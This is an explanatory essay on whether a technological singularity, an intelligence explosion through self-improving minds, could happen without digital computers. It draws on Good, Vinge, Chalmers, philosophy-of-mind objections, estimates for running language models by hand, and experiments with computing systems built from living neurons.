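# Whether a technological singularity needs computers

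## What the singularity is, and four suppositions about losing computers

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which each generation of minds creates a more capable one, leading to runaway growth in intelligence. In most accounts, those minds are computer programs. People write a program cleverer than themselves, that program writes a cleverer one, and so on until the programs far surpass human ability. Some writers think the transition would stay possible without computers, for instance by improving human brains, while others think computers are essential. The dispute is hard to judge because "without computers" and "stay possible" can each mean several different things.

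### Good's argument and Vinge's definition

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism for a singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than people can. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains why each machine could then produce a more capable one. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it can design better machines than people can, so it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided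 that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there is no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. His reply relies on the fact that a builder can get a better machine by spending more, while parents, at least in 1965, had no comparable way to get a better brain.

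Good expected the machine to consist mainly of "vast artificial neural circuitry", perhaps connected by short-range radio, and he thought that early small-scale builders might conceivably use DNA. An ordinary electronic computer would handle the more formal operations alongside the neural network. So Good's argument is about machines, and digital computers (manufactured machines that run stored programs on discrete symbols) have only a secondary role in it. One can also apply the argument to people. If raising the intelligence of brains is an intellectual activity, then people with better brains should be better at it. But Good's wording does not establish that either people or machines would be *enough* better to keep the process going.

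The word "singularity" owes its currency to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who borrowed it from the physics of black holes. Physical models break down at the centre of a black hole, and Vinge thought that models of the future break down once the future contains minds greater than ours. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, identified the event with the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence and listed four means by which science might bring it about:

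1. computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
2. large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
3. interfaces between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
4. biological improvement of the natural human intellect.

He noted that the first three depend on improvements in computer hardware. He also based his forecast on the hardware trend, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

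Biology is therefore the only route on the list that does not depend on better computers. Yet Vinge left it out when he described how the singularity might fail to happen. He mentioned the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had argued against the possibility of machine minds, and a conjecture that single neurons are so powerful that the hardware of 1992 fell short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. If any of this is right, he wrote, "we might never see a Singularity". But none of this would stop people from improving brains, so Vinge's essay gives some support to both sides of the dispute.

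### Chalmers's three senses and the idea of a defeater

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own thinking time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first step takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, infinitely many generations fit into four years. This is presumably physically impossible, as Chalmers says, though the process might still run a long way before reaching a limit. In the core sense, which he adopts, a singularity is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything speeds up or goes to infinity. From here on, "singularity" without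 qualification is used in the core sense.

Whether a singularity needs computers depends partly on which sense of the word is used. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defines it as an event that AIs trigger, so a world without AI cannot have one, whatever its geneticists achieve. Vinge's definition is much more permissive, since a single superhuman mind of any kind would satisfy it. The core sense lies between the two. It allows minds made of anything, but requires that they go on to make better ones.

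Chalmers also rebuilt Good's argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

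The last step, to superintelligence, relies on Good's reasoning. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If every AIₙ creates an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ, a long enough chain reaches superintelligence. The chain holds only if a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to create intelligence, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. His labels fit a world without computers a little awkwardly, because he counts people with brain implants as artificial but leaves it unclear whether wholly biological improvements could amount to AI+. Here it is simplest to read "AI+" as any mind more intelligent than the most intelligent current human.

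Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligence, such as a disaster, a lack of desire, or active prevention. Chalmers's examples are a nuclear war that sets technology back enormously and a decision to block the research because a singularity would be bad. He does not define a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion close to trivial.

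Chalmers concludes only that superintelligence will come if nothing of this sort interferes. That is no reason to think it would come after a disaster or despite a prohibition. Someone who believes a singularity would still happen if computers were lost needs a further argument, which has to start from what people would still have.

### Four ways to be without computers

Suppose that a single catastrophe destroys every digital computer on Earth, along with all data that existed nowhere else. Engineers, printed books, universities and human biology remain. Factory buildings and much of their equipment would also survive, but many factories, including modern chip plants, run on computers and would stand idle until someone found another way to control them. People are free to rebuild computers. In Chalmers's terms the catastrophe is a situational defeater, meaning an obstacle that comes from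 bad circumstances rather than weak motivation, and its effect depends largely on how long recovery takes.

A realistic catastrophe might kill people as well as machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and an early advocate of the singularity, wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) that only an event that sterilizes the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System would prevent a singularity permanently. He thought a war with billions of deaths would probably count as "at least a partial failure".

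A halt to technological progress is a different supposition, because people keep the computers they have. If only hardware progress halts, chips stop improving, but factories can keep making existing ones, programmers can look for better algorithms, and biologists can carry on as before. Vinge imagined something close to this. In his scenario, hardware levels off because people cannot automate the design work needed to improve it further, nothing ever "wakes up", and the world enjoys a golden age that is also the end of progress.

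The halt may instead affect everything. People could then still use every technique they already had, and could teach, organize and have children. But a singularity is probably inconsistent with a total halt, since creating a new and better kind of mind would itself be technological progress. Anyone who says that a singularity could happen "without further progress" must be exempting some field from the halt, and ought to say which. Chalmers admits that it can be unclear whether circumstances such as limited resources block a capacity or mean that it was never there. This distinction doesn't matter for his purposes, but it does here, because a civilization that could build a superhuman mind if it had the parts is in a better position than one that never learned how.

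A permanent ban on AI takes away permission to build it but leaves the machines and the knowledge, and the institutions that enforce it have to be permanent too. Biological research stays legal unless the law also covers it, and biologists can still use ordinary computers. Many writers doubt that such a ban could hold. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage that forbidding it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. In 1999, Yudkowsky thought a complete and enforceable ban was unlikely in the United States unless the singularity became a major public issue. These are reasons to think the supposition will not come true, but they do not affect what would happen if it did, so a case for a singularity under a ban has to assume that the ban works.

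The last supposition is that intelligence cannot run on a digital computer at all. Existing computers, factories and laboratories would keep working, but thinking programs would be impossible, and so would brain emulation, the simulation of a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. In Chalmers's terms, this is an objection to his first premise, at least for digital AI, and not a defeater. People could still use computers to help them think. Good recalled M. H. A. Newman's suggestion in 1946 that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper". That use would survive, as would a good part of Vinge's second and third means, in which human users do much of the thinking.

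Scientific institutions could persist under all four suppositions, and on one view they already do what a self-improving machine would do. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 5* cites John von Neumann's idea of a critical level of complexity. Automata below this level can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build automata more complex than themselves, and the process can become explosive. The essay argues that a self-improving AI would look much like the scientific community, only faster, and that anyone who denies this must believe humans could write a program whose intelligence no arrangement of intelligent people could simulate. This may be right, but people simulating a fast mind by hand might take centuries to reproduce what it does in an afternoon, so the argument helps establish whether a singularity is possible but does little to establish when one would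 happen.

### Possible, likely or soon

Someone who calls the singularity robust may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that it remains possible, meaning that some path to it exists, however long. A stronger claim is that it remains likely, which also requires that people would take the path and reach the end. The third claim is that it will still happen soon, which sets a time limit. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others. For example, showing that selective breeding could in principle produce superhuman minds would support the first claim but, if anything, count against the third.

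Yudkowsky held a mixed position of this kind. In a September 1998 message to the Extropians mailing list, where technological optimists argued about the singularity, he called intelligence enhancement a "Slow Horizon". It runs in a two-stage cycle, in which enhanced people must improve the technology before the technology can improve people. The surgical methods he had in mind require years of lead time and must begin in infancy for full effect. He accepted enhancement as a route but expected the singularity to come from AI. Vinge was more confident that the singularity would occur because it could happen in several ways. How much of that confidence remains without computers depends on how many of those ways fail together.

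### What the early advocates claimed

Yudkowsky came nearest in those years to saying outright that a singularity would survive the loss of computers. In the same month, in a thread about Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every eighteen months to two years), he wrote that humanity's resources would suffice for a singularity given "no technical improvement whatsoever in any field outside my own". He said the point of no return had passed in 1996. His stated reason was that he personally thought he could do it. His claim was about progress stopping in every field except AI research, and the resources he meant presumably included the computers of 1998.

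Yudkowsky repeated the underlying point for years. In a December 1999 message, he complained that people had begun to connect the singularity with graphs after the roboticist Hans Moravec used Moore's law to estimate when AI would match the brain. He insisted that the singularity happens whenever AI or intelligence amplification becomes possible, and that the graphs are only tools for prediction. He later wrote on his website that the singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law". In a taxonomy of the field, Yudkowsky (2007) placed smooth technological curves in the "accelerating change" school and himself in the "intelligence explosion" school.

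Giving up the graphs left intact the claim that a singularity is possible, but it removed the best support for the claim that one is coming soon. Yudkowsky had once illustrated the singularity with a series of halving intervals much like the one above. In 1998 he explained that he had meant the series as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical argument. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) replied that it was by far the most technical argument about timing on Yudkowsky's pages. Yudkowsky has since declared everything he wrote up to 2002 completely obsolete, so these messages are better evidence of how the idea developed than of what he now believes.

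The Singularity Institute, the nonprofit set up in 2000 to pursue Yudkowsky's programme, made a similar argument in its introductory essay *What is the Singularity?*, which a blog reposted in 2010. According to the essay, several independent technologies lead towards smarter-than-human minds, and one is enough. The feedback loop is clearest in an AI that rewrites its own code, but it would also arise, more slowly at first, among enhanced humans. In both of the essay's examples of enhanced humans, the loop still involves a computer. People with brain-computer interfaces design the next generation of interfaces, and biologically augmented people are "working on an Artificial Intelligence project".

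In these passages, Yudkowsky and the Institute denied only that a singularity depends on computers continuing to get faster. They did not mention the destruction of computers or claim that a singularity would survive it. *The Plan to Singularity* even lists making sure "that the computing hardware exists to run that AI" among the things its supporters must do.

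## Whether intelligence needs a computer

The simplest argument that a singularity needs computers is that intelligence needs computers. This claim can mean at least three things. It can mean that only digital computers are intelligent, which is false because brains are intelligent. It can mean that every intelligent system computes, including brains, which is the computational theory of mind and which philosophers dispute. Or it can mean that nothing can exceed human intelligence without digital machines. Only this last claim, if true, would make computers essential to a singularity.

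If brains compute, computation would continue even after the last computer was gone. Better thinking would then not necessarily need better computers, even if thinking is computation.

### What it means to say that the mind computes

Computation here means following a procedure that a Turing machine could carry out. A Turing machine is an abstract device that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, and a finite table determines each step from the current symbol and the machine's state. Turing had in mind people calculating by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains his argument that a suitable Turing machine could replicate any symbolic procedure a person can execute.

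Calling the mind a computing system doesn't imply that it is a computer. The word "computer" suggests a programmable machine, which can imitate other machines when given the right instructions. Most Turing machines are not programmable, and computationalists, who believe the mind is a computing system, usually don't claim that it is programmable. They also don't think it matters what the system is made of, because the same abstract computation could run on silicon chips, neurons, or pulleys and levers.

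The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known argument for the theory. A person who reasons well goes from true premises to true conclusions, but the brain is a physical object, and it is hard to see how a physical process could reliably do this. Logicians have shown that rules based only on the shapes of symbols can preserve truth, and engineers have built machines that follow such rules. If the mind works in the same way, we can explain how it reasons without supposing any special kind of cause. This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are. In 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems of *Principia Mathematica*, and programs have become far better at reasoning since, but their success does not show that brains reason in the same way.

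John Searle argued that the theory is trivial because the molecules of a wall move in so many ways that some pattern among them will match any program, so walls compute as much as brains do. The usual reply is that a system runs a program only if a different input would have led it through the steps the program specifies for that input, and a wall fails that test. This seems a sufficient answer to Searle, but Fodor himself raised a harder problem.

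When people look for the best explanation of some evidence, they weigh how simple a hypothesis is and how well it fits everything else they believe. Both depend on a whole body of belief, while Turing-style computation responds only to the parts of a symbol and their arrangement. Some computationalists reply that clever enough procedures can also respond to these global properties, and others reply that people rely on local shortcuts. Advocates of embodied cognition object that the computational theory of mind treats thought as detached from the body and its surroundings, although a computational model can include senses and movement. Roger Penrose objects to the theory on mathematical grounds.

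Whether brains compute matters little for the singularity. Brains are not manufactured machines, so if they compute, computation does not need such machines. Otherwise, intelligence does not need computation. Chalmers makes a related point about artificial minds, that a singularity does not require them to be computational. If thought relies on physical processes that no algorithm captures, engineers might still build something that uses those processes. Programs and brain emulations might fail in that case, so the dispute does affect which routes to a singularity are open.

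### Paper machines, nations and analogue devices

Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* describes a "paper machine", a person who follows written rules using paper, pencil and eraser. Turing proposed an experiment in which a weak chess player exchanges moves with an opponent in another room, which is either a second weak player or a paper machine. He thought the first player might find it hard to tell which. He advised that the person working the paper machine be both a mathematician and a chess player, so that they could work it fairly fast.

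In a paper machine, a person runs a program by following written rules, without a digital computer. The operator of a chess program could in principle follow the rules without knowing that they were about chess, so the system's skill is distinct from the operator's. If that is right, a clerk could carry out a program that reasons better than any clerk. Such a system would be a counterexample to the claim that superhuman intelligence needs digital machines, though not to the claim that intelligence needs computation.

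The philosopher Ned Block described a thought experiment that used many people instead of one. In the version that *The China Brain* reproduces, he first imagines little men in a head, each with a single task. When a card reads "G" and a particular light goes on, for example, one man presses a button and changes the card to "M". Block then replaces the men with the billion people of China, gives each a two-way radio, and has them realize a human mind for an hour. He was arguing against functionalism, the view that having a mind consists in having the right functional organization. He thought it implausible that the nation would feel pain, whatever its organization. But the singularity argument doesn't require feelings, because Chalmers stipulates that, for its purposes, intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone. By that measure, the nation would be as intelligent as the person it imitated.

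A billion people may not be enough to simulate a mind. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that it would take at least 10 to the power of 30 million people, roughly the number of joint states of a hundred million on-off switches. Numbers get this large when each person handles one possible state of the whole system. If people stand in for parts of the brain instead, the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons come to about eleven for each of the eight billion people now alive.

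The difficulty is then how long the imitation would take. Suppose that a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between neurons), that each synapse passes one signal a second, and that a person needs one second to work out the effect of a signal. Eight billion people would take about three and a half hours to imitate one second of thought, and about seventeen months to imitate the hour that Block describes.

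It is unclear whether analogue devices compute. A slide rule or a Victorian tide-predicting machine works with continuously varying quantities rather than discrete symbols, so it is not a digital computer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* notes that some versions of the theory admit analogue or hybrid computation, and that philosophers of mathematics still debate whether all physical computation is equivalent to a Turing machine's. On the narrow definition used here, a slide rule does not follow a Turing machine's procedure, although a Turing machine can approximate its results. An analogue mind more intelligent than any human would show that digital machines are unnecessary, whether or not its workings counted as computation. It would still be a manufactured device that people would have to learn how to build.

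### Whether superhuman intelligence needs digital machines

Whether intelligence above the human level needs a computer depends largely on how far above it is. A mind slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent living person probably does not need one. Evolution produced the present range of human intelligence without computers, and it would be very surprising if the top of that range were also the limit of what neurons can do. Chalmers mentions the possibility that humans are at a limit, or at a local peak with no easy path upwards, but finds it implausible a priori.

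Superintelligence is a harder case. Chalmers thinks that brain enhancement could start an intelligence explosion, but he suspects that enhancement which keeps a biological core would be "at best a first stage", because biological processing probably has speed limits and the brain's architecture may impose cognitive limits. This is a reason to expect that the most capable minds will not be brains, but it doesn't follow that they must be digital.

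Programming does have an advantage as a way of creating intelligence. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Programming is probably extendible, since almost every program yet written has left room for improvement. He says ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible, because having better sex does not produce more intelligent children, though he allows that genetic engineering might change this. The advantage of digital machines may therefore be temporary, and it makes a process of improvement easier to start without showing that superhuman minds need computers.

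The strongest argument that intelligence does not need a computer is that speed and intelligence are different things. Chalmers assumes that a mind is not more intelligent just because it runs faster. By the same reasoning, a mind is not less intelligent just because it runs slower. A program that outthinks people when it runs on chips would still outthink them if clerks worked through it with pencils, as long as the clerks made no mistakes and the answer was not urgent.

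Some critics of the computational theory would object that minds perceive and act very quickly, while a Turing machine's table doesn't specify how long a step takes. One could define intelligence to require responding in time, which would exclude the clerks, but mostly by changing the meaning of the word. Speed matters in practice under either definition, because a very slow mind cannot drive a car and may take millions of years to design its successor.

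### A language model worked by hand

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by multiplying and adding many learned numbers called parameters. The parameters it uses for a given token are called active, and each requires about one multiplication and one addition. A model with 10¹² active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹² operations per token. If eight billion people divided this work equally, each would handle 125 parameters and do 250 operations per token. At one operation a second, they would produce a token about every four minutes.

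An answer of a thousand tokens would take them three days, and a million tokens of reasoning would take eight years. These figures are far too optimistic, because they leave out sleep, errors and coordination, and few people can multiply long numbers in a second. A model also works in layers, so people on one layer would have to wait for results from the previous one. A smaller model would help a little. In a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models may have about 450 billion active parameters. A model of that size would bring the time per token down to just under two minutes.

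This assumes that someone already has the parameters on paper. Otherwise people must first train the model by adjusting its parameters over a vast number of examples. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take eight billion people about 400 million years.

The largest runs are bigger than that. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or two billion years of hand calculation. It also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But a capable model can take less. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations, and often far less, as 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models had advanced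 the frontier, though Nesov notes that the statement doesn't rule out that the company's strongest models used more. Training a model by hand with 10²⁵ operations would still take 40 million years.

Better algorithms could shorten the work further. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks algorithmic progress might let a developer stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations. He also says computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning too. People without computers would have to do much of that additional work by hand. To finish even the final run within a century, they would need a method that took about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, four million times fewer than 10²⁶.

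Destroying the machines would make the procedure slow and impractical, but it would still be possible in principle. Any civilization able to organize eight billion people to calculate for millions of years could surely build a computer in that time. If intelligence cannot run on a digital computer at all, hand calculation would fail too, because the clerks would be following the same procedure.

Arithmetic is also a poor use of people. Eight billion people doing one operation a second each would do less arithmetic than a single phone. Yet on the rough figures above, each of their brains passes 10¹⁴ signals in that second. A world without computers would have far more to gain from improving how people think than from using them as calculators.

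## If a computer could not reproduce human thought

Several philosophers and scientists have argued that no digital computer could think as people do. They attack different parts of what Chalmers calls the emulation argument, which holds that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. J. R. Lucas denied that the human mind is a machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no program could reproduce what the brain does. John Searle and Ned Block allowed that a program might reproduce it, but denied that the program would therefore have a mind. Some dualists believe that a nonphysical cause helps to produce human behaviour. Several of these arguments would do little to weaken the case for a singularity even if they were sound.

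### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which derive theorems from axioms by fixed rules. If a system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a mechanical procedure can list, then some true statement about numbers has no proof in it. Gödel showed how to construct such a statement, now called the system's Gödel sentence. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, used the theorem to argue against machine minds:

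1. If a mathematician's mind is a machine, the statements she can prove are the theorems of some formal system.
2. That system is consistent and includes arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, the system cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
4. The mathematician can see that the sentence is true.
5. So she can do something that the system cannot, and her mind is not that machine.

Nothing in the argument depends on which machine it is, so Lucas concluded that the mind is no machine at all.

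Most logicians and philosophers reject the argument, usually because they dispute its claim that the mathematician can see that the sentence is true. From Gödel's theorem she can conclude only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, she would have to know that the system is consistent. A system that captured everything a human mind could prove might be far too complicated for anyone to tell whether it is consistent. People also contradict themselves, so the system that describes them may not be consistent.

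In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose (1994) developed the argument further and concluded that mathematical understanding is not algorithmic. He attributed this understanding to quantum processes in the brain that current physics does not fully describe.

If Lucas was right, then for every machine there is at least one truth that people can see and the machine cannot prove. But the machine need not be worse than people at designing machines. A program with this limit might not count as ultraintelligent by Good's definition, but his mechanism relies only on the ability to design better minds. To block it, a critic would have to show that this kind of design requires non-algorithmic insight, which Gödel's theorem does not establish.

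### Rules and skill

The AI programs of the time stored facts as explicit symbols and applied explicit rules to them. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, concluded that programs of this kind could never match human intelligence. He argued that human skill depends on a sense of what matters in a situation, which no set of rules can supply. A person who relied on rules would need further rules to tell when each one applied, and then rules for applying those.

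This is a good argument against trying to write down everything an intelligent system needs to know, but a much weaker one against computers. As Chalmers notes, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanism that works below the level of symbols, like a connectionist network, in which simple units adjust the strengths of their connections with experience. Today's language models are networks of roughly this kind, and they run on digital computers. The computer follows rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but nobody has given it rules for recognizing what matters in a conversation.

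Dreyfus also thought that people's bodies and needs shape what they find relevant. He may be right, in which case programs without bodies or human needs may never think quite as people do. But a singularity requires capable minds, and they don't have to be humanlike.

### The Chinese room and the lookup table

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook and passes back the characters it prescribes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle claimed that a computer running a program only manipulates symbols by their form, and that the man does the same without understanding any Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

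The usual reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorized the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

The singularity argument does not depend on settling this dispute, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are good. If the people outside asked how to build a more intelligent room, its reply would be as useful as one from an equally able Chinese engineer.

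*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes an even simpler machine. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, so programmers could in principle list them all and mark those in which the machine's replies make sense. The machine would then find a marked conversation that matches the exchange so far and print its next line. It would pass as a person for the hour, but Block thought it obvious that it would have no intelligence of its own, because the programmers had done all the thinking. If he was right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

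Nobody could build this machine. If an hour's conversation has 10,000 characters and only two choices for each character make sense, there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ conversations to store, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The example is about the concept of intelligence, so it only needs to be possible in principle. A table would also be a poor way to start an intelligence explosion. For it to contain the design of a better mind, the programmers would have to go through every possible design and recognize the good ones, which is most of the work of inventing them.

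### A non-physical cause

Many dualists think that consciousness is not physical, but this alone doesn't threaten the singularity. If consciousness has no effect on behaviour, a machine could behave just as intelligently without it. A dualist objection needs stronger premises: that some part of the mind is non-physical, that it makes a substantial difference to what people do, and that nobody can emulate or artificially create it. If all three are true, human-level AI may be impossible, even on a machine that isn't a computer.

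Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for the strong form. Even if consciousness does help to cause behaviour, he sees little reason to think that people couldn't emulate its role, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. Strong dualism would rule out artificial minds, but it would not rule out better human ones, because parents already produce new human minds by reproduction, whatever those minds consist of.

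### Chalmers's reply and Vinge's concession

Chalmers believes that all these objections fail, but he can answer most of them without refuting them. He first argues that a singularity doesn't require artificial minds to be computational. Penrose regards the brain as a mechanical system, and Dreyfus allows that it may be one. If the brain exploits non-algorithmic quantum processes, engineers might build another device that exploits them too. Chalmers then sets aside Searle's and Block's objections by judging intelligence on behaviour alone. He says a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was truly conscious or intelligent. The only remaining obstacle would be a non-physical cause that nobody could reproduce.

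Chalmers has another version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence", so it doesn't rely on a definition that Searle and Block would reject, since they deny that behaviour is all there is to intelligence. Suppose G is an ability such that any gain in it brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems that have it. Suppose H is something people care about, such as skill at a particular kind of reasoning, and that it rises with G. If people can create systems with more G than they have themselves, then both G and H will explode unless something prevents it. Chalmers's example of G is programming ability, and Searle can accept that a program writes excellent programs while denying that it understands them.

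Chalmers also says the process could in principle start with a system that is less intelligent than people overall but able to improve itself. So even a program that could never reproduce all of human thought might begin an intelligence explosion, though he thinks it is not obvious that such systems exist.

Chalmers's reply to Penrose relies on the claim that people could build another kind of mechanism. One reason to believe this is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce it much faster. Critics can answer that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too complex to duplicate. Even if they are wrong, the argument is little help in predicting when people would succeed. He expected AI within centuries, but if thought depends on physics that nobody yet understands, there is no good basis for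 any such estimate.

Vinge conceded much more when he allowed that there might be no singularity if Penrose or Searle was right, because people would then be unable to automate the design of better hardware. This concedes too much to Searle, since the Chinese room's answers are as good as a person's and automated design needs only good answers. The concession to Penrose makes more sense, because if no program can match human insight, design may continue to depend on people, and hardware may level off as Vinge feared.

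If neurons do something that no computer can do, engineers could still use neurons. In his essay, Vinge suggested that researchers build "composite systems" that rely on biological life for the features people don't yet understand well enough to implement in hardware.

### What computers could do by late 2026

Recent mathematics makes it much harder to believe that computers cannot match human insight. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose proofs a computer checks step by step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification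 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. A defender of Penrose could therefore credit Alpöge with the crucial insight. It is harder to credit a human with the October result that Anthropic (2026) reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve.

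None of this refutes the argument from Gödel's theorem. Lucas and Penrose were concerned with statements that a given formal system cannot prove, and a proof in Lean is a proof in a formal system. A program that simply listed every possible proof would eventually reach this one. It is surprising, though, that a program could help to find it in a reasonable time, and stored answers can't explain that, because nobody already had a proof. The result is evidence against the idea that finding deep proofs takes a kind of insight that only brains have. That idea would have made Penrose's view a serious obstacle to a singularity.

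The proof does not affect Searle's argument, because he never denied that a program could produce excellent answers. Lean illustrates his point, since it checks proofs by their form without needing to understand what a prime number is. It remains an open question whether Claude understood the proof or was conscious of anything while working on it.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, human understanding. They argued that the race to solve famous problems harms mathematics, not that machines cannot think.

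A critic can still hold that computers lack some ability that these results do not test. Mathematical proofs are unusual in that a machine can check them. Designing a better mind may require judgements that are harder to check, and success in mathematics is weaker evidence that computers can make them.

### What a non-digital mind would lack

Even if, despite this evidence, thinking does need something no digital computer can provide, Chalmers's reply keeps artificial minds possible. But they might not have the features that make a runaway seem likely. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) lists advantages that may help an AI improve itself. People can copy intelligent software and can edit its source code far more quickly than DNA. Software can also run on faster processors, take on extra memory and work without sleep. Most of these advantages come from being software, so a mind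 made of something else may have few of them.

The greatest loss would probably be the ability to copy a mind easily. A trained language model is a list of numbers, so an operator can make a thousand identical copies of it in an afternoon. If a device stores what it has learned in the physical state of its parts, copying it means measuring all those parts and setting the parts of another device to match. This would be impossible for a mind that depended on its exact quantum state, because quantum mechanics rules out perfect copies of an unknown state. Nobody knows whether a rough copy would be good enough.

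If minds could not be copied, each new one would have to learn for itself, as each child does. An improvement to one mind would spread to others only if its makers understood it well enough to build it into the next generation. Minds would also be harder to edit, for similar reasons. The effect on speed is less clear, since a device based on the brain's processes might run no faster than a brain, or engineers might find a faster version.

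An intelligence explosion would still be possible despite these losses, because more intelligent devices could design better devices and better ways of making and teaching them. But the generation time, or the time each round of improvement takes, would now include manufacture and education. Vinge's concession is easier to defend as a claim about pace, because a process that software might complete in years could take a non-digital civilization many lifetimes.

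### Computers made of living neurons

Researchers have been building systems like Vinge's composites for more than twenty years. They grow neurons on an array of electrodes that stimulates the cells and records their activity. An ordinary computer connects the array to a task. According to *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, DeMarse and colleagues used such a culture to control the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft.

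The best-known experiment is DishBrain, which Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) described in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*. They connected cultures of human or mouse neurons to a version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes signalled the position of the ball, and activity in other regions of the culture moved the paddle up or down. The cells received a brief, regular burst of stimulation when the paddle hit the ball, and four seconds of unpredictable stimulation when it missed. The researchers relied on a theory that neurons act to make their input more predictable. If the theory is right, the cells should learn to avoid missing.

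Across 239 sessions, both kinds of culture kept rallies going significantly longer in the last fifteen minutes of a session than in the first five. Three control groups did not improve: electrode arrays without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a simulated paddle driven by random noise. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the feedback, and only cultures that received both the predictable and unpredictable signals improved over a session. But performance did not rise significantly from day to day over three days. The "sentience" in the title means only responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes.

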